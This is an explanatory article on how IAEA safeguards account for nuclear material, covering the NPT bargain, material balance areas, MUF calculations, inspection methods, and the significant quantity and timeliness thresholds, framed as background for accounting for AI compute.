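# Nuclear material accountancy under IAEA safeguards, and whether AI compute could be accounted for in the same way

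## What IAEA safeguards are meant to detect

Nuclear safeguards are the technical measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states have not turned nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Madden, a safeguards evaluator at the agency, put the number of states under safeguards at 192 in *Viewpoint* (2026). In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

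Most of this activity supports a form of bookkeeping. A state that has promised not to build nuclear weapons keeps accounts of its uranium, plutonium and thorium, in grams or kilograms, and inspectors compare the accounts with the material itself. The unusual physical properties of nuclear material do much to explain why this practice, now more than half a century old, has worked as far as it has. They also bear heavily on whether governments could account in the same way for AI compute, meaning the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models and the computation those chips perform.

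### Why a bomb needs uranium or plutonium

A nuclear explosion begins with a chain reaction. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. Only a few isotopes (variants of an element that differ in their number of neutrons) sustain this reaction well. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines fissile isotopes as those that neutrons of any energy, including slow ones, can split, and gives uranium-233, uranium-235, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241 as examples. Uranium-238, by far the most common isotope of uranium, cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself.

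Very little of the material needed for nuclear weapons occurs naturally. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, and plutonium occurs only in traces. Anyone trying to make a bomb therefore has two main routes. One is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. The other is to put uranium in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and decays into plutonium-239, and then to separate the plutonium chemically. Thorium irradiated in the same way yields uranium-233, so states must account for thorium too.

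Reactors also produce neptunium and americium, which might be usable in a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's governing board considered both in 1999. It judged the risk from neptunium considerably lower than that from uranium or plutonium, and the risk from americium practically nil at the time, and chose a lighter monitoring scheme for them.

### The fuel cycle

Civil nuclear power uses the same elements as nuclear weapons and some of the same plants. The whole chain of plants, called the nuclear fuel cycle, runs roughly as follows.

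Mines and ore-processing plants produce a concentrated uranium oxide called yellowcake. A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when heated. An enrichment plant separates this gas into one stream with a higher proportion of uranium-235 and another with a lower proportion. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5% uranium-235. A fuel fabrication plant converts the enriched gas into uranium dioxide powder, presses the powder into pellets, seals the pellets in metal rods and bundles the rods into fuel assemblies. An assembly then spends several years in a reactor, where much of its uranium-235 splits and some of its uranium-238 becomes plutonium. The operator may store the spent fuel indefinitely or send it to a reprocessing plant, which separates the uranium and plutonium from the radioactive waste products of fission.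 The plutonium can go back into reactors, mixed with uranium as "mixed oxide" fuel.

The material can become usable in weapons at two points on this path. Enrichment plants can produce high-enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% uranium-235, and reactors produce plutonium whenever they run. High-enriched uranium, uranium-233 and nearly all plutonium count as direct-use material, which can be made into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or irradiation. Natural and low-enriched uranium count as indirect-use material.

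Plutonium in spent fuel is also direct-use material, although anyone who wanted it would first have to separate it from the intensely radioactive fuel around it. Reprocessing does this separation, which makes a reprocessing plant far more sensitive than a reactor.

A country with a peaceful nuclear programme may hold tonnes of nuclear material, and its enrichment plant could in principle enrich uranium beyond the level used in reactor fuel to the level needed for a bomb. Banning the material would mean banning much of the nuclear industry, so governments chose to permit the industry and count the material.

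### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

They wrote that choice into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. The text, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those states are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

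Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars non-nuclear-weapon states from making or acquiring nuclear weapons, and Article III requires them to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, Article IV confirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and know-how. The nuclear-weapon states promise in Article I not to hand over weapons or help others to get them, and all parties agree in Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Article III also bars all parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will apply. A party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

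Each non-nuclear-weapon state then signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The model is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The agency's Board of Governors approved it in 1971, according to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997). Of the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards in 2024, 182 had such agreements. The other eight were the five nuclear-weapon states, which volunteer facilities for inspection, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular items.

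"Comprehensive" means that safeguards cover all of a state's nuclear material in peaceful activities. In paragraph 1 of the agreement, the state accepts safeguards on this material on its territory or under its control anywhere. Paragraph 2 gives the IAEA both the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all of it. Laura Rockwood, then a section head in the IAEA's legal office, said in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Transcript of Interview with Laura Rockwood* (2006) that a state must first provide a list of all its nuclear material and a list of all its nuclear facilities, with information on the facilities' design.

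Rockwood also pointed out a gap that negotiators left deliberately. The promise rules out nuclear explosives but not other military uses, because some governments wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered submarines. A state may take material out of safeguards for such a use after informing the IAEA and agreeing on an arrangement. No state had done so by the time of the 2006 interview.

### The state keeps the books and the IAEA checks them

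Under paragraph 7 of INFCIRC/153, the state sets up and runs a national system to account for and control its nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies the system's findings, partly through its own measurements and observations. In practice, plant operators measure the material and keep records, a national or regional authority collects the records and sends reports to the IAEA, and inspectors check the reports against the records and the material.

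IAEA safeguards work much like a company audit, except that the government responsible for the accounts may itself be cheating, possibly with the plant operator's full cooperation. Competent national bookkeeping helps, but it cannot establish whether the government is cheating. Without independent measurements, inspectors would only be reviewing paperwork.

States limited how intrusive safeguards could be. The IAEA may require only the minimum information it needs, must protect commercial secrets, and must avoid hampering a country's nuclear industry. If a state considers some design information especially sensitive, inspectors can examine it on the state's premises and leave it there. The agency should concentrate its effort on the stages of the fuel cycle that involve material from which someone could readily make a weapon.

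The objective, set out in paragraph 28, is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", together with deterrence through the risk of early detection. The IAEA has no duty to physically prevent a diversion. Its inspectors report it, and governments have to decide how to respond. The drafters did not give numbers for "timely" and "significant". According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group of technical experts later had the job of supplying them.

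Paragraph 29 describes material accountancy as a measure "of fundamental importance", with containment and surveillance as important complements. These are chiefly seals and cameras. An intact seal on a container is evidence that nobody has opened it since the last measurement, so inspectors do not need to measure the contents again. A camera over a storage pond can record the movement of a fuel assembly. Accountancy comes first because neither seals nor cameras can establish how much plutonium was there to begin with.

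Paragraph 30 requires the IAEA's technical conclusion to state, for each material balance area, how much material is unaccounted for over a given period and how accurate that figure is. A material balance area is a facility, or a bounded part of one, with its own account. Material unaccounted for is the amount that should be present according to the books, minus the amount the operator finds in a physical inventory.

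### Diversion "for purposes unknown"

The basic undertaking in paragraph 1 of INFCIRC/153 concerns diversion to nuclear weapons or other explosives. Paragraph 28 also covers diversion "for purposes unknown". Myron Kratzer, who took a leading part in developing the document, pushed for this addition. *For purposes unknown* (2025), by a former colleague of Kratzer's, explains that inspectors only have to detect that material is missing, without finding out where it went or what anyone meant to do with it.

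This wording spares the IAEA a standard of proof that it could hardly ever meet. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, an analysis for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, notes that inspectors are unlikely to find a weapon and will more probably find signs of weapons-related work. The wording also suits material accountancy, which can show that eight kilograms are missing but cannot establish a motive.

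Measurement error alone will produce shortfalls at some plants, so the phrase should not be read as making every shortfall a violation. Carlson argues that the Board of Governors cannot infer diversion just from not knowing the purpose. It needs enough evidence to think diversion more likely than not, and it must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers.

Under paragraph 19, the Board may also report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It must first consider how much assurance safeguards did provide and give the state every reasonable chance to respond. A government therefore gains less by blocking inspectors, because the resulting uncertainty can itself be grounds for a report. By 2022 the IAEA had reported six states for various kinds of non-compliance.

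The meaning of "diversion" has also caused some dispute. In accountancy it means removing declared nuclear material from peaceful use for weapons or for unknown purposes. Carlson objects that this is too narrow as a legal definition, because a state could escape the prohibition by never declaring the material. That seems right about the law, but accountancy can only detect the loss of material that has been recorded. To look for undeclared material, the IAEA needs other information and wider access, which many states have granted under an additional protocol.

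### Where the accounts begin and end

Paragraph 33 excludes uranium mining and ore processing from safeguards. The full procedures begin only when material pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment leaves the plant or process stage that produced it, usually during or just after conversion. Before that point, a state must tell the IAEA about certain exports and imports of uranium and thorium, but it keeps no full account. This cut-off saves inspectors from tracking large quantities of ore and concentrate that are many steps away from a weapon. It also means that a state can mine uranium and make yellowcake domestically without recording either in the material accounts.

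Safeguards on material terminate when the IAEA determines that it has been consumed, diluted until it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity, or become practicably irrecoverable. Uranium-235 that has split in a reactor is recorded as a nuclear loss. Whether plutonium in waste qualifies depends on how hard it would be to recover. If a state exports material, its responsibility ends when the recipient state takes over. A state may also request exemptions for small holdings, such as a total of up to one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium. Otherwise the material stays on the books, for decades if necessary.

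### Counting items and measuring bulk material

How well anyone can keep such accounts depends on the form of the material. Item facilities, which include most reactors and fuel stores, hold material in countable units that stay intact while they are there. Inspectors count the fuel assemblies, read their identification numbers, check them for tampering and take some measurements from outside. If the records list 157 assemblies and inspectors find 156, they can identify the discrepancy without statistics.

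Even nuclear material accounts include some calculated quantities. Nobody weighs the plutonium forming inside a fuel assembly, but operators can calculate the amount from the power the reactor has generated.

A bulk facility handles nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas, or as large numbers of small pieces, such as pellets, that are not individually identified in the accounts. Conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants are bulk facilities. Staff must weigh, sample and analyse the material. Every measurement has some error, and some material sticks to pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure, so the account almost never balances exactly, even when the operator is honest. Some plants handle both bulk material and individually identified items. A fabrication plant, for example, receives gas and ships numbered assemblies, and the IAEA may keep separate accounts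 for the bulk and item areas.

Enrichment and reprocessing, which can give a state high-enriched uranium or separated plutonium, both take place in bulk facilities. Inspectors therefore have to rely on imperfect measurements at the plants where a loss would matter most.

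## How the accounts are kept and checked

Nuclear facilities account for their material within defined zones called material balance areas. Under the IAEA's model agreement, it must be possible to measure all the nuclear material that enters or leaves each area, and to establish how much is inside on a given day. Staff can then calculate whether any has gone missing. A reactor usually forms a single area, while a fuel plant may have several.

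### Drawing the boundaries

The IAEA uses the plant's design to choose the areas. Before nuclear material enters a new facility, the state sends the agency a description of the layout, the form and location of the material, its route through the building and how the operator intends to measure it. Inspectors visit to check that the building matches the description. They may repeat this check until the agency confirms that the plant can no longer handle nuclear material.

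The size of an area is a compromise. A single area around a large industrial site would combine the errors of every scale and laboratory into one figure, which could hide a loss in one building. Smaller areas make a loss easier to locate, but the operator has to measure more internal transfers. Under the model agreement, the agency must relate the size of each area to how accurately the operator can balance its account. It should also use walls, seals and cameras to help show that no material is leaving unmeasured. A state can request a special area around a commercially secret process step, so that inspectors can check what goes in and out without studying the process.

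A state can group many laboratories and other small users into one "catch-all" area if none of them customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. The effective kilogram gives more weight to more sensitive material. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, while a kilogram of uranium enriched to 5% counts as 0.0025.

Within each area, the agency selects key measurement points, where the material is in a form that makes its flow or inventory measurable. In a fuel plant, these would include the scales where gas cylinders arrive, the place where finished fuel leaves, the waste drums and the storerooms. Powder moving through a furnace is much harder to measure than powder in a sealed can, so most of these points lie before or after processing.

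Key measurement points are one kind of "strategic point", a category that also includes places for seals and cameras. On a routine inspection, inspectors have a right of access only to the agreed strategic points and the records, so how much the system covers depends largely on choosing those points well.

### Recording each batch

The operator records nuclear material in batches. A batch is a portion of material that a single set of measurements or specifications can describe, such as one fuel assembly, a group of similar drums or the contents of a tank.

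For a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the operator subtracts the weight of the empty cylinder from that of the full one. Suppose this leaves 2,200 kg of the compound. About 67.6% of that weight, or 1,487 kg, is uranium. If the uranium is enriched to 4%, the cylinder holds about 59.5 kg of uranium-235. The operator keeps the weights and laboratory results so that an inspector can repeat the calculation.

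Reports list plutonium in grams, and natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium in kilograms. For enriched uranium, they list both the total grams of uranium and the grams of fissile isotopes in it. A code for each batch shows whether staff measured it in the material balance area covered by the report or accepted a figure from elsewhere.

Every change in the inventory gets its own entry. Increases include imports and receipts from other areas, and decreases include exports, shipments and measured waste. The state must send these changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred, so an entry for 1 March could arrive as late as 30 April. That is too slow to give quick warning of a theft or diversion. The state must send a special report without delay if it has reason to think it has lost more than an agreed amount of material, or if a container or barrier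 has changed unexpectedly so that someone could remove material.

### Booking material that no longer exists

The accounts record the nuclear material that a reactor destroys and creates. "Nuclear loss" covers material that nuclear reactions have turned into other elements or isotopes, and "nuclear production" covers new fissionable material, chiefly plutonium.

If a reactor discharges fuel that has lost 1,300 kg of uranium and gained 250 kg of plutonium, the operator records the loss as "nuclear loss" in the uranium account and the gain as "nuclear production" in the plutonium account. The figures differ because most of the missing uranium has split into lighter elements, which the accounts do not cover. The operator must log the reactor's heat output because calculating both figures requires it.

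If operators did not record the loss, uranium would appear to be missing from every reactor. A state could also accumulate plutonium outside the accounts if production went unrecorded. Operators continue to make entries after the fuel leaves the reactor, because some plutonium decays in storage. Half of any quantity of plutonium-241 decays into americium in a little over 14 years, and the operator records this as a nuclear loss too.

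### Taking a physical inventory

The book inventory is the amount that should be present, calculated by taking the amount found at the last physical inventory, adding all later increases and subtracting all later decreases. The operator has to find out how much is actually there, typically once a year.

To take inventory in a bulk plant, staff usually stop the process or run it down, empty the equipment as far as possible and collect the material in labelled containers. They then measure the material and list each item. If a seal has kept a container closed since it was last measured, they can use the earlier measurement. Inspectors arrive during the inventory or soon after it to check the list against the material. They also make interim visits during the year.

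A power reactor may run for 18 months between refuellings, and nobody can count the fuel assemblies in a closed core. Inspectors check the fuel outside the core and rely on the seal that has been on the core since the previous inventory. They check the assemblies in the core when the operator next opens the reactor.

Within 30 days of taking the inventory, the state must send the IAEA a material balance report with a list of every batch. The report closes the account with this equation:

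MUF = (beginning inventory + increases) − (decreases + ending inventory)

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the amount of material recorded in the books minus the amount staff found, so it is negative when they found more than was recorded.

### A store where the answer should be zero

A hypothetical store for spent fuel has its own plutonium account. It begins the year with 300 assemblies containing 1,500 kg of plutonium. During the year it receives 50 assemblies containing 250 kg from a nearby reactor and ships out 20 containing 100 kg, and 6 kg of plutonium decays. When staff take the inventory, they find 330 assemblies, which contain 1,644 kg according to their records, after allowing for decay.

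MUF = (1,500 + 250) − (100 + 6 + 1,644) = 0 kg

In an item area, any result other than zero points to a problem, such as a bookkeeping mistake or a missing assembly, and someone must investigate. A zero is good evidence that all the assemblies are present. It is no evidence that their plutonium content was calculated correctly in the first place, because each account repeats the original figures and nobody measures the plutonium again.

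### A fuel plant where the answer will not be zero

Now take an invented plant that turns low-enriched uranium hexafluoride into fuel assemblies. Its balance for the year, in the order that a material balance report follows, might look like this:

| Entry | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---:|
| Beginning physical inventory | 40,000 |
| Receipts, using the shipper's figures | +300,000 |
| Shipments of finished fuel | −296,000 |
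| Measured waste | −300 |
| Ending book inventory | 43,700 |
| Shipper/receiver difference | −100 |
| Adjusted ending book inventory | 43,600 |
| Ending physical inventory | 43,520 |
| Material unaccounted for | 80 |

The enrichment plant that supplied the gas recorded 300,000 kg of uranium. The fuel plant measured the same cylinders and found 299,900 kg. The gap of 100 kg is the shipper/receiver difference. It has its own line because it arose before processing began, perhaps because the two plants' instruments disagree slightly or because someone removed material on the way. Using the fuel plant's own measurement of its receipts, the equation becomes:

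MUF = (40,000 + 299,900) − (296,000 + 300 + 43,520) = 80 kg

At an enrichment of 4%, those 80 kg would contain 3.2 kg of uranium-235. The uranium may be stuck in pipes and filters, or it may be in waste that staff measured badly. It may never have existed, if a scale at the entrance reads slightly high. Someone may also have taken it. The equation gives the same result in each case, so evaluators first estimate how large a gap measurement error alone would be likely to produce, a quantity called sigma MUF.

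The next year's account opens with the 43,520 kg that staff found, so the missing 80 kg drops out of the running total. If a thorough cleaning later recovered all 80 kg from the filters, that year's balance would tend to show a gain. The IAEA therefore also adds up MUF over several years. Random errors tend to cancel out in this sum, but a steady loss and a badly calibrated scale both push it in one direction.

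### Auditing and matching the records

Inspectors need reliable figures before they can compare them with the material. At the plant, they compare the accounting records with the operating records, such as those of a reactor's heat output or a tank's calibration. They update the book inventory from their previous visit and check that the state's reports to the IAEA agree with the plant's records. An audit can catch arithmetic mistakes, missing entries and claims that do not fit how the plant has been running, but not forgeries that are consistent across all the documents.

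The agency also uses "transit matching", a check that no single plant controls. It pairs each shipment in one area's accounts with a receipt in another's, both within and between states, and sends states the results twice a year. A shipment with no matching receipt shows up as an unmatched entry. If the amounts differ, there is a shipper/receiver difference to investigate. False reporting is harder when material crosses a border, because two governments' reports have to agree.

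States must also notify the IAEA before exporting more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material, normally at least two weeks before it is prepared for shipping, so that inspectors can measure and seal it.

### Measuring the material

The IAEA's glossary distinguishes three sizes of defect, meaning a difference between an item's declared and actual contents. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing. In a partial defect, some fraction of it remains. In a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing, but this can add up to a large amount across many containers. Inspectors need more precise methods to find smaller defects.

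Inspectors count and identify the items and check them against the operator's list. This quickly and inexpensively shows whether a fuel assembly or drum is missing, but it does not reveal a dummy assembly or a drum whose contents someone has replaced.

Inspectors can weigh a container to check whether it is lighter than recorded. For a liquid, they can calculate the mass by multiplying the volume in the tank by the density. Neither method identifies the material, so a substitute of the right weight could go undetected.

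Non-destructive assay instruments measure radiation, heat or other physical properties without opening or damaging the item. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, which a gamma-ray spectrometer uses to identify the isotopes in a container and estimate the enrichment of any uranium. Gamma-ray scanners can also check that a sealed fuel rod contains pellets along its whole length.

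Neutron counters help measure how much nuclear material is present. A nucleus that splits releases several neutrons at almost the same moment, and the counter detects neutrons that arrive close together. The rate of these arrivals depends on the amount of fissionable material. Plutonium produces enough of these neutrons by itself, but uranium needs a neutron source to make some of its nuclei split. Hydrogen or fluorine in the container can distort the reading, so operators have to calibrate the counters with suitable standards.

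Spent fuel under water gives off a blue glow called Cerenkov radiation, which inspectors can view through a device above the pond to distinguish irradiated fuel from items that are not fuel. A newer instrument images the gamma rays from inside a fuel assembly and can detect the removal of a single rod. Non-destructive assay thus catches most of the substitutions that counting and weighing miss, including many partial defects.

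Detecting small discrepancies requires **destructive analysis** in a laboratory. Inspectors take a few grams or less from a container they have weighed and normally send the sample to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria. Chemists dissolve the sample and determine the proportion of uranium or plutonium. They measure the isotopes with a mass spectrometer, which separates charged atoms by mass. Multiplying these results by the weight of the contents gives the amount of nuclear material in the container precisely enough to reveal a bias defect.

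The accuracy of the figure depends on how well the sample represents the material. If the powder in a drum is badly mixed, a spoonful from the top may differ from the rest, and even a perfect analysis of it would then give the wrong total. Shipping radioactive samples also takes time, but for uranium, inspectors can use a portable system to measure both concentration and enrichment at the plant.

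Inspectors cannot analyse everything, so they select items at random, using quick methods on many and precise ones on fewer. They also test the operator's measurement system by watching staff calibrate instruments, having the plant measure standards whose true values the agency knows, and obtaining duplicates of the plant's samples. These checks can reveal a scale or laboratory whose results are consistently too high or too low, an error that might otherwise look like lost material or hide a real loss.

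### Seals and cameras between visits

Each of these measurements describes the material at one moment. Between inspections, seals, cameras and automatic detectors help the agency maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is and how much there is.

Some seals are simple single-use devices with a unique number and markings. Others send a signal around a fibre-optic loop and record the time of every opening and closing. Inspectors have to examine the container and the way the seal is attached as well as the seal itself, because someone could cut into the container elsewhere and leave the seal intact.

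Alongside the cameras, radiation detectors at doorways can register passing fuel. Some reactors refuel while running, which makes a yearly count of the core impractical, so automatic counters tally the fuel bundles as they come out. If the state agrees, these systems send their data directly to the IAEA, encrypted and authenticated so that the agency can tell whether the data are genuine.

Seals and cameras can detect an unreported opening or movement, but they also produce false alarms, such as when a camera fails or a worker accidentally breaks a seal. According to the IAEA's glossary, such an anomaly does not necessarily mean that someone removed material. To find out, inspectors verify the material again. Where that would be very difficult, as with fuel inside a welded storage cask, the agency normally uses two independent containment or surveillance measures so that one failure does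 not leave a gap in the record.

### How a state could falsify a balance

A government that diverted nuclear material would have to make its account balance or explain the discrepancy. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes several broad ways a government might try to do this, and the agency has at least one check against each.

A state could hide a diversion of nuclear material by overstating what left an area, for instance by declaring too much waste, or by understating what arrived or what its reactors produced. Inspectors can measure the waste, match shipments with receipts and compare declared plutonium production with operating data. At some research reactors, instruments monitor the temperature and flow of the coolant so that inspectors can calculate the reactor's power without relying on the operator's figures. This can also reveal whether the operator has been irradiating undeclared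 material.

A state could remove material and leave the operator's records unchanged. The operator's balance would look normal because the declared inventory would still include the missing material, so only independent measurement could expose the removal. The IAEA's safeguards glossary calls this "diversion into D", after the statistic D, which evaluators calculate from the differences between the operator's figures and the inspectors' measurements.

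A state could also report the inventory truthfully and let the missing material appear in MUF, hoping that evaluators would attribute it to measurement error. The agency tests whether MUF is too large to be measurement error and tracks how it changes over several years. This check is weak at plants with very large flows or poor measurements. A state might also try to bring MUF to a convenient value by adjusting unverified waste or nuclear-loss entries, so inspectors need to check those too. Similarly, a state could hide a loss during transport in the shipper/receiver difference.

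The agency can check for these two forms of diversion at once by recalculating the balance with its own measurements. Suppose the operator of the invented fuel plant declares an ending inventory of 43,520 kg, but inspectors measure a random sample and estimate from it that the whole stock is 43,400 kg. If the other entries are unchanged, the inspectors' estimate of MUF is 200 kg, not 80 kg. Evaluators still have to allow for error in the inspectors' measurements, but the operator cannot hide a loss just by leaving it in the declared inventory.

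An operator could also borrow material from a second plant during an inspection, so that inspectors count it twice. To prevent this, the IAEA can inspect both plants at the same time or within a short period. At fuel fabrication plants, it can instead use random inspections at short notice. The operator regularly sends operating data to a secure electronic mailbox, often daily. Inspectors can then compare the material with what the operator reported before learning of the visit.

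A state could substitute dummy items or less valuable material. Counting items would not reveal this, but non-destructive assay is designed to detect it. A state could also tamper with seals, cameras or data, so the agency looks for signs of tampering and has specialists test its equipment for weaknesses before authorising it. If a state obstructs the inspectors, no instrument can solve the problem, and the agency has to take it up with the government and, if necessary, the Board of Governors.

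### The scale of the work

The newest figures come from a video the IAEA showed at its safeguards symposium in November 2026. According to Xinhua, the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states in 2025. Inspectors collected nearly 1,000 samples, and the agency bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. It checked about eight seals for every field verification but collected about one sample for every three verifications. These ratios suggest that the system relies heavily on preserving earlier measurements.

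The IAEA counted more than 3,000 verification activities in 2024 at over 1,300 facilities and smaller locations, an average of just over two per location. Its effort varies between locations. The IAEA's model agreement limits routine inspections to one a year at places that neither hold nor process more than five effective kilograms of nuclear material. Above that level, the limit for a reactor or sealed store is 50 person-days of inspection a year, where a person-day is up to eight hours of access by one inspector. For other plants with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, the annual limit is at least 450 person-days and rises with the amount of material.

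At the end of 2023, four parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty were still outside the accounting system. They had not yet brought a comprehensive safeguards agreement into force, Nuclear Engineering International reported, so the IAEA could draw no conclusions about them. Massimo Aparo, the head of the agency's safeguards department, said in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* that the amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards were still increasing. The published totals for field verification show no matching rise between 2024 and 2025.

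## How much material matters, and how soon its loss must be noticed

The IAEA's advisory group of technical experts spent several years defining "significant" and "timely" in numbers, and submitted its figures in 1977. The physicist Thomas Cochran writes in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the group offered the figures as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and that the IAEA accepted them as such. The agency still uses most of them.

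### Significant quantities

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives these values:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---:|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| High-enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
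| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

For the fourth row, the agency treats 10 tonnes of natural uranium or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium as one significant quantity.

These amounts include an allowance for material that a state would lose while converting it to metal and shaping it. They are different from critical masses, which are the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction under particular conditions. A critical mass varies with the material's shape, density and surroundings, and depends heavily on its enrichment. *Significant Quantities Rant* (Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper, 2012) gives a critical mass of 28 kg for uranium enriched to 90%, with a reflector around it to return escaping neutrons. At 20% enrichment, the figure is about 400 kg. The 28 kg contains almost exactly one significant quantity of uranium-235, which the paper calls a coincidence, and the 400 kg contains more than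 three.

For high-enriched uranium, the threshold refers only to the uranium-235, so the total weight of uranium depends on the enrichment. At 60% enrichment, one significant quantity is:

25 kg ÷ 0.60 = 41.7 kg of uranium

At 90% enrichment, the uranium would weigh about 28 kg, and at 20% it would weigh 125 kg. The 41.7 kg of uranium would weigh about 62 kg as uranium hexafluoride, and the container would add to that.

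People often count significant quantities from the total mass of uranium without first calculating how much of it is uranium-235. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues criticised a White House blog post that described 400 kg of high-enriched uranium as enough for 16 bombs, a figure that comes from dividing 400 by 25. Some of the uranium was enriched to only about 36%. If that were the average, the 400 kg would contain 144 kg of uranium-235, or fewer than six significant quantities.

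The threshold for low-enriched and natural uranium is three times as high, and a state would still have to enrich this material, losing some uranium-235 in the depleted uranium left over. Cochran calculated that producing 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium takes about 5 tonnes of natural uranium if the enrichment plant extracts most of the uranium-235, and about 11 tonnes if it leaves much more behind. The IAEA's figure of 10 tonnes is near the top of that range.

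Uranium enriched to just below 20% still counts as low-enriched, so one significant quantity is 375 kg, containing 75 kg of uranium-235. Cochran pointed out that further enrichment could turn this into about 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium, which is three significant quantities.

### From conversion times to deadlines

The IAEA decides how soon it should detect a loss by estimating the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the finished metal parts of a weapon. It then sets a timeliness goal for each broad class of material, which is the time within which it aims to detect the sudden loss of one significant quantity.

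| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, high-enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

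Pure compounds tend towards the shorter end of the one-to-three-week range, and scrap towards the longer end. Irradiated fuel takes longer because it needs reprocessing, and low-enriched uranium takes longest because it needs further enrichment.

The estimates assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They exclude the time needed to transport the stolen material and assemble the device. A state that still had to build a plant would take longer. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study that put the construction time for a simple reprocessing plant at four to six months.

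Cochran reconstructed the production schedule of the Hiroshima bomb and concluded that Los Alamos made the last of the bomb's uranium components in nine days or less. That fits the IAEA's estimate of seven to ten days for metal, although the evidence comes from one wartime laboratory working at full speed.

In principle, the goals should allow about as much time for detection as conversion takes. For irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, the IAEA chose the longest conversion time in each range. For separated plutonium and high-enriched uranium, it chose a month, which is longer than any of its conversion time estimates for those materials. If inspectors visit a plutonium store monthly and a state empties it the day after a visit, the state could have finished weapon components before the inspectors return.

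Cochran called this gap puzzling. He also argued that a month is too short for an effective response, because the IAEA's staff would have to write a report, its Board of Governors would have to consider it, and governments would then need time to apply pressure. Shortening the goal to a week would address the gap but do little to give governments more time to respond. He concluded that states without nuclear weapons should not have a significant quantity of separated plutonium or high-enriched uranium, or the plants that produce them. Governments rejected that approach when they wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they have mostly accepted the short warning time that results.

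### Sudden and gradual diversion

A state could take 8 kg of plutonium in one night, or about 670 g a month for a year. The IAEA calls the first abrupt diversion and the second protracted diversion. A smaller diversion can also count as abrupt if it removes a large fraction of a facility's material.

The timeliness goals apply to abrupt diversion, which inspectors look for on interim visits during the year. A separate goal, the quantity component, covers gradual diversion. To meet it, inspectors must do enough work to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity over the whole material balance period, usually a year, and that the plant has not secretly produced or separated direct-use material. The main evidence is the annual balance, including material unaccounted for.

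A state that takes plutonium slowly can therefore have most of a bomb's worth before the year's accounts close. The one-month goal for separated plutonium gives no assurance against this. Heinonen (2017), a former head of IAEA safeguards, writes that in practice the agency gives more weight to the quantity component than to the timeliness component when it draws its conclusions.

For both components, the IAEA aims for a set probability of detection rather than certainty. Its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) lists 20%, 50% and 90% as planning levels. The choice depends on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection, and the level is higher for direct-use material. Whether a large plant can meet such targets depends on how accurately it can measure its material.

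### Is eight kilograms too much?

The 8 kg threshold for plutonium has had critics for decades. Cochran and Paine called the IAEA's values for direct-use material "technically indefensible" in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons* (1995), written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. They proposed 1 kg each for plutonium and uranium-233, and 3 kg of uranium-235 for high-enriched uranium.

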